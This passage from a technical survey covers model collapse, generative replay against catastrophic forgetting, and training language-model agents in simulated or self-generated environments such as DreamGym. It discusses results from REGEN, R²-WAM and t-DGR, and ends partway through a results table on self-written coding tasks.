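*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines when a small disturbance dies out as models retrain on one another's output. Each model trains on its own real data, with a weight of 1, and on synthetic data, with a total weight of λ. An amplification factor β, which rises with λ, measures how strongly the model passes on a disturbance in that synthetic data. If two models take all their synthetic data from each other, a disturbance shrinks when the product of their factors is below 1. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 give 0.75, so a model that dampens disturbances can compensate for one that amplifies them.

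In larger networks, long-term behaviour depends on the loops that can carry a disturbance back to where it started. Wei and colleagues also show that sharing synthetic data makes the models more alike, even if their real data differs. Their analysis holds only near an equilibrium. It also assumes exact access to each distribution, so it leaves out the sampling error that causes collapse in the normal-distribution example.

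### What carries over to a replay buffer

A replay buffer usually has a fixed size, and once it is full, each new transition pushes out an old one. Suppose it holds a million real transitions, and each round replaces the oldest 100,000 with synthetic ones. After ten rounds no real transitions are left, and the generator is training under replacement. If the buffer deletes at random instead, about 35 per cent of the real transitions survive ten rounds, but only about 27 of the million survive a hundred.

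Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proves that collapse occurs with probability 1 in regression and in repeated fitting of a normal distribution, unless the dataset grows fast enough or old data stays in it. A full buffer neither grows nor keeps its old data. Schaeffer and colleagues describe experiments on a compromise, in which all the data stays in storage but each generation trains on a sample of it. The test error seems to level off, though this had not been proved when they wrote.

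An agent can do something that these analyses omit, which is to collect new real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left this case to future work. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports earlier results in which regular additions of new real data prevented collapse. A small extension of the regression example gives an idea of how much is needed. If a share p of each round's training set is new and real and the rest comes from the latest model, each fit keeps only 1 − p of the previous model's error before adding its own noise. The squared error then settles at

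1 / (1 − (1 − p)²)

times its value after the first fit. This is about 1.3 if half the data is real, 5.3 if a tenth is, and 50 if a hundredth is. A systematic shift of b per fit settles at b/p, or ten times b when a tenth of the data is real. New real data therefore gives a limit where replacement alone gives none, but with a small real share the limit may be too high to be useful.

The calculation assumes that the new data covers everything the generator has to predict. But a buffer that is half real data may contain no recent real transitions for a door the policy has stopped trying, so the generator trains only on its own output for that door. A designer who relies on the overall share of real data could easily miss this. Keeping some old real transitions permanently would help, provided the environment hasn't changed.

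Bertrand and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can be stable if the first model is good enough, enough of the data is real, and each new model starts from its predecessor's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers of leading language models do not train this way. But many agents do keep updating the same world model, so the proof may apply better to them, as long as the first version is accurate enough.

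### Is it all one phenomenon?

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, claims that collapse in language models, image generators and reinforcement-learning policies follows one "universal law of closed-loop information processing". The law concerns entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its outcomes and equals log k when there are k equally likely outcomes.

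In Chen's account, a system repeats three steps:

1. It draws m samples from its current distribution.
2. It mixes them with a varied outside source, called the reservoir, which makes up a share λ of the mixture.
3. It fits its next distribution to the result.

Without a reservoir, the theory predicts that expected entropy falls until it is no higher than about log m. With a reservoir, entropy stays above λ times the reservoir's entropy minus an allowance for imperfect fitting. Real data can serve as the reservoir for a language model. For a policy, Chen uses an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions more randomly.

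The theorem is weaker than the claim. With 100 samples per round, the upper limit on entropy is log 100. An agent with four actions can never have an entropy above log 4, so this limit does not imply any collapse of its policy. The proof also assumes a limit on how fast the gradient of the entropy function can change. Ordinary entropy has no such limit when probabilities are close to zero, where rare events disappear.

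High entropy is not the same as accuracy, either. Chen repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own output, with or without 10 per cent real data. These are the averages at the ninth iteration:

| How the model wrote | Real data | Perplexity on real text | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | None | 198 | 0.04 |
| Most likely word each time | 10% | 54 | 0.07 |
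| Random sampling | None | 99,108 | 0.42 |
| Random sampling | 10% | 60 | 0.44 |

With random sampling, the model trained without real data wrote text almost as varied as the model trained with it, but predicted real text very poorly. Results differed greatly between runs, but the gap in prediction is too large to dismiss. The real data evidently kept the model close to real text as well as adding variety.

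The image experiment supports the comparison better. Chen retrained a generator of handwritten digits on its own output for 60 generations. The entropy of the digit classes, which has a maximum of 2.30, fell to 1.30 without real data but was 2.20 with 20 per cent real data. The generator's training losses stayed low in both cases, so the collapse was visible only in an outside measure. Language models and image generators can thus both collapse when retrained on their own output, and mixing in real data helps both.

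In Chen's policy experiment, by contrast, the environment supplied the rewards, and Chen describes no learned generator. An agent moves along a line with a reward peak of 1 at one point, a peak of 10 further away, and a low-reward valley between them. With almost no entropy bonus, the agent stayed at the lower peak because it did not explore, which is an old problem in reinforcement learning. A larger bonus made it try other actions, whose real outcomes corrected it, and it found the higher peak. Inside a faulty world model, the same randomness could just as well lead the agent to more false rewards.

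Many failures in Dyna-style agents involve no loss of variety. MBPO's critic failed on humanoid-stand because its world model predicted rewards near zero, and the Doom agent learned to exploit its world model's failure to form fireballs. Both world models were trained only on real data. Collapse in text and image generators can reasonably count as one family of failures, but Chen's evidence does not show that policy failures belong to it.

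Repeated training on generated data does not always end in degradation. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that generations of learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset. This dataset may differ from the original, which would be a serious fault in a world model but may be an advantage in a language passed between generations of speakers.

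*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes model collapse from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned from an old one. A network that rehearses old tasks on its own generated samples is at risk of both.

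## Generative replay of past tasks in continual learning

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for every task, and training on a new task doesn't penalise changes that ruin earlier skills. The loss can be almost total. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy on four sequences of ten tasks. The policy succeeded in about 94 per cent of attempts at a task just after learning it, but by the end of a sequence its average success rate over the ten tasks was 12.5 per cent.

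Rehearsal, the usual remedy for forgetting, mixes data from earlier tasks into the training data for the new one. This only works if the earlier data is still available. Privacy rules may forbid keeping it, and a company may release a trained robot policy without the demonstrations used to train it. Generative replay needs no stored data, but it is prone to the copying errors that cause model collapse.

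### Rehearsal without stored data

Anthony Robins proposed an early version of generative replay, called pseudo-rehearsal, in 1995. It feeds random inputs to the old network, records the outputs, and mixes these pairs into the training data for the next task. Training then penalises changes to the old outputs. Ans and Rousset report that pseudo-rehearsal significantly reduced forgetting on several sequences of tasks.

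Random inputs can be enough if the task is to link simple binary patterns, but random pixels look nothing like a photograph. Shin and colleagues therefore used a generator's samples instead, with a saved copy of the old learner supplying the answers. The next generator trains on these samples and the new task's real inputs, while the new learner minimises

r × (error on the new real examples) + (1 − r) × (difference from the saved learner's answers on the generated inputs)

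The weight r sets how much the new task counts. A small r protects old skills at the expense of the new one.

In one test, the network learned to recognise handwritten digits over five tasks, with two digits in each. With generative replay, it finished almost as accurate as a network that rehearsed real images of the earlier digits. Rehearsing random noise with recorded answers did not prevent forgetting. On photographs of house numbers, Shin and colleagues found that performance fell somewhat even with generative replay. They warn that the method depends heavily on the quality of the generator. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) adds that good generators are hard to train one task at a time, or on complex data.

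### Why the first task is copied most often

The learner has real data only for the current task, so samples of an earlier task pass through every generator trained since. When the learner reaches its eleventh task, the samples of the tenth task come from a generator trained on real data for that task, while the samples of the first task have passed through ten generators in a row.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generator spoils 5 per cent of the correct samples and never repairs a bad one. During the eleventh task, 95 per cent of the tenth task's samples are still correct, but only 77 per cent of the sixth task's and about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) of the first task's. Every training set contains plenty of real data, but only for the new task, so the samples for each old task degrade as they would in a generator trained under replacement. Label errors can accumulate in the same way, because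 each learner labels the samples for its successor.

Copying can be much more accurate than that. Shin and colleagues trained five digit classifiers in a chain, using real images only for the first. Accuracy fell from 98.81 per cent to 98.56 per cent, so four rounds of copying raised the error rate by about a fifth. But this was an easy case, because handwritten digits are simple to generate and the networks didn't have to learn anything new while copying.

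### Blurred images and generative distillation

Errors built up much faster in *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023), which trained diffusion models on ten classes of image, two at a time. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs. With ordinary generative replay, the generated images of earlier classes became smoother and less detailed with every task. By the end, a T-shirt was little more than a noisy silhouette and a cat was an extremely blurry shape.

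Part of the damage came from generating rehearsal images in few denoising steps. To save time, the old model used only 2 steps per image on Fashion-MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, which left the images slightly blurred. The next model learned to produce blurred images, and using so few steps again blurred them further. Using 100 steps reduced the damage but did not remove it.

The remedy, *generative distillation*, changes the training target. Ordinary replay adds noise to a generated image and trains the new model to predict that noise, which amounts to learning how to restore the blurred image. Distillation trains the new model to make the same prediction as the old model instead. For the i-th task, the loss is

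(1/i) × (error on new images) + (1 − 1/i) × λ × (squared difference between the two models' predictions)

where λ balances the two parts. The generated image now serves only as a point at which to compare the models, so its blur does much less harm. The change adds 6 to 13 per cent to the time per training step.

Masip and colleagues scored the final models with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. They also trained a classifier that rehearsed earlier classes on each model's images:

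| How the image generator trained | FID, Fashion-MNIST | FID, CIFAR-10 | Classifier accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Classifier accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real data so far | 15.5 | 31.9 | 92%* | 77%* |
| New classes only | 68.8 | 55.8 | 17%* | 19%* |
| Generative replay | 211.8 | 96.4 | 50% | 26% |
| Generative distillation | 23.5 | 42.3 | 72% | 31% |
| 100 stored real images | 33.3 | 42.3 | 79% | 12% |
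| 1,000 stored real images | 21.6 | 49.6 | 76% | 13% |

\* These classifiers trained on the real data directly, without generated images.

Ordinary replay had a worse FID than no rehearsal. But a model trained only on new classes can still make sharp images of them, and on Fashion-MNIST it had largely stopped producing the old ones. More surprisingly, rehearsing on badly degraded images of clothes still raised classifier accuracy from 17 to 50 per cent.

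The distillation results are probably slightly inflated, because Masip and colleagues chose λ by running the whole Fashion-MNIST sequence several times and keeping the best value. A system that trains on each task only once can't tune λ this way. But they used the same λ on CIFAR-10, and distillation still clearly beat ordinary replay.

### Why poor samples can preserve a skill

A rehearsal sample only has to preserve the learner's old outputs, and an unrealistic sample can sometimes do this. For example, if a learner outputs a weighted sum of d features, its outputs on d random inputs give d equations for its d weights. These equations are almost always independent, so they determine the weights. Any learner of the same form that matches those outputs will therefore behave identically on every input, including real ones it never rehearsed.

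A large network is much more flexible, so it can match every recorded answer on random pixels and still change its answers on real digits. This would explain why noise failed in the experiments by Shin and colleagues. The samples have to be close to the inputs the network uses the skill on, and a blurred image of a T-shirt may be close enough for a classifier.

Masip and colleagues also tried distillation with pure noise in place of generated images. This method scored 38.9 on Fashion-MNIST, far better than ordinary replay. Noise probably works here because it is one of a diffusion model's normal inputs. The resulting model still produced too many images of the newest classes.

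If this account is right, replay should fail when the generator stops producing some situation. A robot might keep its everyday skills but forget how to respond to a rare jam, because the replayed samples no longer include one. A test on typical cases would not reveal the loss.

Replay should also fail when a generated state is paired with the wrong action. If the old policy labels each generated state, the label is by definition the old behaviour. But some generators produce the image and the action together, and if the two don't match, replay teaches the wrong action. This matters more for an agent than for a classifier because one wrong movement can ruin a whole attempt at a task.

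Even perfect replay preserves the old policy's faults along with its skills. If the old policy swings a robot arm too close to people, its outputs will include that movement, and training on them will help the next policy keep it.

### Atari games and simulated robot arms

*Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly, 2019) applied generative replay to a world model that learned three Atari games in random order, returning to each game three times. Before each new training period, saved copies of the world model and policy generated 1,000 simulated rollouts. Each rollout began from a random point in the model's compressed image space, so the method needed no stored frames. The world model then trained on equal numbers of real and simulated rollouts, and the policy trained to match the saved policy's action probabilities on the simulated ones.

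Rehearsal largely preserved the world model's predictions in all three games, but it clearly helped the policy only in *River Raid*. In *Tutankham* the agent generally earned no reward with or without rehearsal, so there was nothing to forget. In *Crazy Climber* the difference was not significant, perhaps because the agent could relearn the game each time it returned. The network that compresses the images had trained on all the games in advance, which removed one source of forgetting from the experiment.

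A follow-up with six games somewhat supports the idea that missing samples cause forgetting. Nothing controlled which games the generator produced, so some appeared less often than others, and prediction error tended to rise more for games with fewer samples. Ketz and colleagues warn that even the small losses they saw could accumulate over hundreds of tasks.

*T-DGR* (Yue, Liu and Stone, 2024) reports much better results for policies. It uses Continual World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns ten tasks in sequence, such as moving objects. The policy imitates 100 demonstrations per task, each up to 200 steps long. When the policy rehearses an old task, a diffusion model takes a step number and generates a state that might occur at that step, and the previous policy supplies the action.

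The model generates each state separately, so errors don't compound as they do in a step-by-step rollout. The states don't have to form a sequence that could actually occur, because the policy learns from one state and action at a time.

| Method | Average final success on ten tasks | Success lost after learning each task |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all tasks together | 97.0% | – |
| No rehearsal | 16.4% | 78.8 points |
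| Step-by-step generated rollouts | 28.4% | 68.6 points |
| States generated without step numbers | 75.0% | 17.8 points |
| t-DGR | 81.9% | 14.4 points |

The diffusion model got worse at reproducing old tasks as it learned new ones, although its quality sometimes recovered on the next task. The policy lost 14.4 points and finished 15 points below one trained on all the tasks together, so Yue and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model's decline was too small to affect the policy. Nobody separated the effect of that decline from other causes of forgetting. Still, success fell far less than the image experiments would suggest. One likely reason is that each state is a list of 39 numbers, such as the positions of objects, which is much easier to reproduce than an image.

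A good generator was essential. When a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator, replaced the diffusion model, t-DGR's success rate dropped to 17.4 per cent, about the same as with no rehearsal. PackNet, which reserves some of the network's weights for each task, performed about as well as the diffusion version without using replay. It scored 81.4 per cent with no measurable forgetting, but it needs the approximate number of tasks in advance.

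### Robots that generate their own demonstrations

By 2026, some robot policies could generate their own rehearsal data. A *world action model* is a network, usually built on a video generator, that predicts both the robot's next actions and the camera images that should follow. Because it is both a policy and a world model, it can take the instruction for an old task and generate an artificial demonstration with video and actions.

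Two systems that use this ability are REGEN (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*) and R²-WAM (proposed by Fang and colleagues).

| | REGEN | R²-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps from old tasks | Text instructions and the network's weights | Text instructions, the weights and a cache of generated rollouts |
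| How a rollout starts | From real images of the current task | From an image the network generates from the instruction |
| How a rollout ends | When predicted reward stays near its maximum for three steps, or at a maximum length | At a fixed length, then cut where a separate vision-language model judges the task complete |
| When it generates a task's rollouts | Again before every new task | Once, just after learning the task |

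Both groups tested their systems on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Govind and colleagues trained a network on six tasks together, then added four more one at a time, rehearsing ten generated rollouts per old task. This table gives the average percentage of a task's initial success that the network later lost:

| Task set | No rehearsal | REGEN | Old policies rerun in the simulator | Stored human demonstrations |
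|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 82.6 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Different goals | 100 | 44.9 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Different layouts | 99.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

(For different goals, another comparison in the paper gives REGEN's loss as 38.7.)

REGEN prevented more than half the forgetting on every task set, but was still far behind rehearsal on real data. The reruns also use behaviour from a learned policy, but take the outcomes from the simulator, and they did nearly as well as human demonstrations on two of the three sets. The main problem therefore seems to be the generated images and how well they match the actions, rather than the use of the network's own behaviour.

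On the layout tasks, Govind and colleagues also had to start REGEN's rollouts from the object layouts of earlier tasks, because a rollout cannot easily include an object that is missing from the first image.

REGEN's generated video became steadily blurrier over the four added tasks, and forgetting increased as quality fell. Within each rollout, the model takes its own blurred frames as input, and the finished rollouts then become training data for the network that generates the next set. In many generated demonstrations, the actions also did not match the video. At the first stage, 83 per cent of the videos showed the robot succeeding, but only 42 per cent of the action sequences worked when the researchers ran them in the simulator.

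R²-WAM addresses both problems. Because it generates each task's rollouts only once, samples of the first task pass through one generator no matter how many tasks follow. In the earlier illustration, the share of correct samples would stay at 95 per cent. R²-WAM checks the actions by running them in a simulator that contains only the robot and comparing the robot's movement there with its movement in the video. It generates 40 rollouts per task and keeps the 20 with the closest match.

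The check picks out better rollouts. In a separate test that started from real images, the actions completed the task in 82.5 per cent of the best-matching fifth of rollouts and 41.2 per cent of the worst-matching fifth. But the check does not cover the objects the robot handles, so it can miss a video in which the bowl moves incorrectly even though the hand moves correctly.

Cutting the rollouts mattered as much. The network can't detect when a task is finished, so after placing a bowl on a plate it might pick the bowl up again. With 20 rollouts per old task on the layout tasks, final success was 76.1 per cent with raw rollouts, 80.8 per cent with cutting alone, 70.8 per cent with the movement check alone and 94.0 per cent with both. Fang and colleagues suggest that the aimless movement at the end of uncut rollouts made the movement check unreliable.

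R²-WAM achieved an average success rate of 92.7 per cent across four task sets, compared with 94.6 per cent using the same number of real demonstrations. On a real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich, it completed 89.5 per cent of the steps, compared with 91.8 per cent using real demonstrations and 28.5 per cent without rehearsal. REGEN was less successful in its own real-robot test, where the loss fell only from 96.3 to 60.5 per cent over three tasks. The two systems use different networks and training schedules, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of R²-WAM's changes.

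Fang and colleagues also found that forgetting can be hard to see in the video a network generates. Without rehearsal, learning one more task cut the network's ability to infer the right actions from real images to 8 per cent of its original level, while its video predictions kept 78 per cent of their original score. A developer who checked an old skill by watching generated video could easily conclude that the robot still had it.

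### Generated rollouts or a few real ones

If no earlier data exists, generative replay should be compared with forgetting. By that standard even REGEN is useful, although a robot that loses a quarter of its success on old tasks would need retesting before anyone relied on it. If earlier data exists, generative replay should be compared with replaying a small buffer of real episodes, which is hard to outperform.

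Fang and colleagues compared real and generated episodes on the layout tasks, using 1, 5, 20 and 50 episodes per old task. Final success was 11.2 per cent without rehearsal, 69.6 per cent with one real episode per task, and 79.2 per cent with one generated episode. They suggest that a generated rollout shows the network's typical way of doing a task, while a single human demonstration may be unusual. They report that real episodes were slightly ahead with the larger buffers, and that adding more than 20 episodes of either kind helped little. At 20, final success was 94.0 per cent with both, but the network forgot slightly less during training with real episodes.

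Saving space is not a good reason to prefer generated data in these experiments. R²-WAM's cache holds as many episodes as the real buffer it replaces. On Fashion-MNIST, the extra copy of the generator that Masip and colleagues keep during training has 42.9 million weights, or about 170 megabytes at four bytes each. A thousand of the dataset's small grayscale images would take about one megabyte, and storing them gave a slightly better FID than distillation.

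On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 31 per cent accuracy with distillation and only 12 or 13 per cent with the buffers. In the buffer runs, however, the classifier rehearsed on images from a generator that had trained on the buffer. The comparison did not test rehearsing the classifier directly on real photographs, which anyone with a thousand of them could do.

A designer can also permanently keep a recording of a rare event, such as a jam, in the buffer, whereas a generator might never reproduce that event.

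Generated rollouts can also supplement real data. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) studied a Dreamer-style agent that learned four small gridworld tasks and kept all its real experience. The world model still predicted old tasks' rewards accurately, but the policy forgot one of the tasks in all three runs. Nijjer's method, dream rehearsal, starts from stored states of old tasks, imagines 15 steps with the current policy, and trains the policy to imitate the best quarter of the rollouts. The final score on the vulnerable task averaged 0.815, compared with 0.684 when the policity imitated successful real episodes, possibly because the imagined rollouts cover the states that the current policy reaches, as MAD-TD's synthetic data did. The evidence is limited to three runs on simple tasks.

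The choice of rollouts to imitate was critical. One task had lava that ended the episode on contact, and most imagined rollouts on that task ended before their 15 steps were up. The first scoring rule kept adding predicted value after the episode's predicted end, which made the ranking almost random, and 10 to 38 per cent of the rollouts that the policy imitated ended in lava. Nijjer changed the rule to ignore everything after the predicted end and to rank rollouts that reached a reward above those with only a predicted future reward. After the change, the agent's pass rate on later tests of that task rose from between 19 and 42 per cent, depending on the run, to between 67 and 100 per cent.

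## Language-model agents trained on simulated or self-produced trajectories

A language-model agent's experience is mostly text: a task, the agent's commands, and the responses of a website, terminal or software tool. A language model can write either the commands or the responses, so there are two quite different ways to train on generated experience.

Language-model agents can train on simulated trajectories, in which a language model plays the environment and writes its responses, which may be false. They can also train on their own attempts at a task, scored by a program, a second language model or the agent itself. If a reliable program does the scoring, the outcomes are real even though the model wrote every word it trains on. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count all of these scoring methods as self-improvement, provided the training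 loop runs without people.

### A website written by a language model

DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues built at Meta in 2025, simulates websites and text games. Its generator, the experience model, receives the task, the current state, the agent's action, the earlier steps and a few similar transitions retrieved from a replay buffer. It writes an explanation of what the action should cause, then the next state and the reward. The reward is 1 if the action completes the task and 0 otherwise. States are short descriptions, such as a list of products and buttons, rather than web page code.

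The experience model is a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. It learned to simulate the sites in WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, from 4,800 recorded trajectories, many of them successful runs by agents on a public leaderboard. A stronger language model first wrote an explanation for each recorded transition, and the experience model then trained to reproduce both the explanation and the real next state.

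The same model also writes new tasks, which are harder variations of existing ones. DreamGym has the agent attempt each existing task several times, then selects the tasks whose rewards have the highest variance. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when it succeeds half the time. *GenEnv* (2025) similarly trains an environment model to write tasks that match the agent's current ability.

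This selection rule depends on the simulated rewards being correct. If the agent can never complete a task but the experience model wrongly marks half its attempts as successful, the rule gives that task the highest possible score.

### Where DreamGym reuses its own output

DreamGym's buffer starts with real trajectories, but the system keeps adding generated ones, so the experience model predicts new states partly from its own earlier output. If it generates a "confirm order" button on a page that has none, the false transition enters the buffer, and the model may retrieve it as an example of how the site works when an agent next reaches a similar page. *ParaAgent*'s cache can similarly repeat made-up responses. DreamGym can also base new tasks on ones it generated earlier, although a cap on the share of synthetic tasks keeps the original ones in training.

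Chen and colleagues did not test whether this feedback makes the simulator drift. They had another language model grade 100 randomly sampled trajectories for consistency, variety, informativeness and false content, but these grades cannot show whether late trajectories were worse than early ones. Without the buffer, the success rate fell from 63.9 to 59.2 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 13.3 to 9.7 per cent on WebArena. So retrieving from the buffer helps, but they did not compare the growing buffer with one that held only real data.

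### Training in DreamGym and in the real environment

Chen and colleagues trained three language models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives the range of success rates over the six combinations. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real transitions | 59.9–68.1% | 47.0–81.1% | 4.8–7.3% |
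| DreamGym only | 58.1–68.3% | 40.5–72.7% | 9.1–14.5% |
| DreamGym, then 5,000 real transitions | 63.9–75.0% | 49.1–82.4% | 9.7–13.9% |

DreamGym roughly doubled the success rate on WebArena, but the rate remained low. The paper's text gives success rates above 30 per cent, which its results table contradicts. Training in the real environment was also at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once, some attempts failed to execute properly, and the official scoring program misjudged some tasks.

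On ALFWorld, where real training worked well, DreamGym did worse than real training in all six combinations, by 2 to 9 percentage points. A short period of real training afterward more than made up for this in most cases. Across WebShop and ALFWorld, the combined method beat full real training in 9 of 12 comparisons and came within about one percentage point in the other three. Although the paper lists DreamGym's real data as zero, its experience model had trained on thousands of real trajectories.

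Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a policy update made in the simulator. Let G be the improvement the update appears to make there, estimated on the states that the old policy visits. The real improvement is at least

G − 4γV_max δ / (1 − γ)² − 2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

R_max is the largest possible reward, V_max is R_max / (1 − γ), and δ limits how far the update may change the policy in any state. The last term is a version of the simulation lemma, where ε_R is the largest reward error and ε_P is the largest share of misplaced probability. It is doubled because it applies once to the policy before the update and once to the policy after.

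With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, perfect rewards and an ε_P of 1 per cent, that last term is 3.6. An agent in DreamGym can earn at most 1 per task, so no improvement in the simulator could outweigh this term. Reducing it to 0.1 would require an ε_P below 0.03 per cent for every state and action. PPO and GRPO discourage large policy changes but don't prevent them, so an update may exceed the limit δ. The theorem also assumes a fixed simulator, while DreamGym's changes as its buffer grows. The evidence for DreamGym therefore comes from its test results.

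The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that agents trained in Simia-RL, a language-model simulator, outperformed agents trained in the real environment on a set of office tasks, perhaps because the simulated responses were more consistent. The survey also warns of "hallucination drift" once the agent reaches states that the simulator never trained on.

### Tasks that succeed only in the simulator

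Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, measured how well success in a simulated game carries over to the real game. An agent attempted 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. It attempted each task once in the real game and once with a language model writing the game's responses. Long and colleagues then replayed the commands from the simulated attempt in the real game.

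| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent carrying a tissue box typed a "put" command that the game does not support. In the real game, nothing would have happened. The model prompted to simulate the game output that the box was in place and kept every later response consistent with that, so the agent completed the task from a state the real game would not have reached.

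The 3 per cent figure understates how useful the simulator would be to an agent that can still react, because in the real game that agent would see an unsupported command fail and try another. But an agent trained on such rollouts would receive a reward for the unsupported command.

Long and colleagues propose Trace2Env, a system that turns recorded games into a reference book of commands, rules and examples. It also keeps an explicit record of the current state, and a program checks each proposed change to that record before accepting it. In the tissue-box task, Trace2Env correctly responded that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help and found the right command, "move". Long and colleagues have not yet trained an agent in Trace2Env.

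Keeping track of state is hard for language models even when they have all the relevant information. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven leading models the full current state, a tool call and the tool's source code. The models had to predict the tool's response and the resulting state. They were almost perfect when the call changed nothing, but much worse when it changed something. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.2:

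| Number of changes to the state | Response exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3–6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7–12 | 26% | 4% |

Exact matching is a harsh test, and some correct answers depend on details, such as the time on a clock, that the stored state may omit. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But the gap between the two columns is still worrying. A simulated shop could respond "order placed" without reducing its stock, and the agent would not notice the error until much later.

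Training on real transitions helps a great deal. A small model that Liu and colleagues trained for this task predicted the new state better than all seven leading models. *From Word to World* (2025) applied the same kind of replay test to a fine-tuned simulator. Replayed commands succeeded 96 per cent as often as the agent did when acting directly in ALFWorld, 91 per cent as often in SciWorld and 92 per cent in TextWorld, another text game. In more open-ended environments the simulator tended to drift, and weaker agents made this worse by taking actions unlike those in the training data.

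A simulator's response can also look right but omit a crucial detail. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) gives the example of a simulated shopping page that reproduces almost everything except the product the agent needs. The paper therefore trains the simulator to produce responses that lead the agent to the same decision it would make on the real page. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many synthetic environments are simpler than the real ones, so an agent may do well in them and still fail elsewhere.

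### Rise and collapse with a correct grader

Training an agent on its own attempts requires no simulator, but it can be unstable even on tasks where a program can score each attempt correctly. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on competitive programming problems. The model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a grader ran each one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one 200-step run, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent within 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by the end.

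The training method was REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. It changes the model's weights by

reward × (the direction that makes this attempt more likely)

With rewards of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, training makes every correct solution more likely, and wrong ones have no direct effect. The correct solutions that the model already writes most often receive the most updates, so the model can quickly narrow to a few patterns. Lin concludes that the model became too specialised in brittle patterns and overwrote its broader programming ability. The set of problems never changed, so this was not catastrophic forgetting of an earlier task. Lin tracked only the success rate during training, so the loss of variety is a plausible but unmeasured explanation.

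The dramatic curve comes from a single run, and individual readings vary a lot. When Lin restarted training from step 50 and from step 150, for 20 steps each, the two runs ended at 81 and 0 per cent but averaged 27 and 24 per cent.

Lin also trained models in chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting from a model produced by an earlier run. Within a run, the success rate peaked at 34 per cent on average and ended at 17 per cent. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because the peak is the highest of 20 noisy readings. The chains' final success rate is better evidence of a decline. It averaged 11.8 per cent over five seeds, well below the original model's 25 per cent. But the result depends on the test used. After five runs, the models scored 12.3 per cent on one set of held-out problems and 41.5 per cent on another, where a much larger untrained model scored 34.2 per cent. The decline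 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Strongly penalising the model for moving far from an earlier version did not help in a test with three 50-step runs in a row, which ended at 7, 10 and 8 per cent. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each run to the damaged model from the previous one.

Changing the algorithm to GRPO helped more. GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem and makes below-average attempts less likely. Chains trained with it ended at 20.7 per cent. The drop within each run was about as large as before, but less of the damage carried over to the next run. Stopping each run soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version brought REINFORCE to 22.2 per cent. Combining GRPO with early stopping improved two of three chains, but the third fell to zero in its last run.

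### When agreement becomes the reward

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer. An agent can instead answer the same question several times and reward each answer for agreeing with the others. This works if the most common answer is usually right.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 8. Out of 16 attempts, ten give 7, four give 8 and two give other numbers. If the reward is the share of attempts that agree, each 7 gets 0.625 and each 8 gets 0.25. The average reward is about 0.46, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Eventually all 16 attempts give 7. Every attempt is then wrong but gets the full reward, and because the rewards are equal, they provide no training signal to change the answer.

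Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, observed this failure in a system that writes its own tasks. A single language model plays both roles in a loop:

1. It writes a short Python program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program twice. A gate admits the task only if the program runs and produces the same output both times.
3. The model predicts the output 16 times.
4. Each prediction earns a reward, either for matching the real output or for agreeing with the other predictions.

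Pu and colleagues tested both rewards with and without the gate. They repeated the experiment in a small invented language in which every program that runs returns a single, unambiguous number.

| Gate | Reward for predictions | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, mini-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Matching the real output | 71% | 61% |
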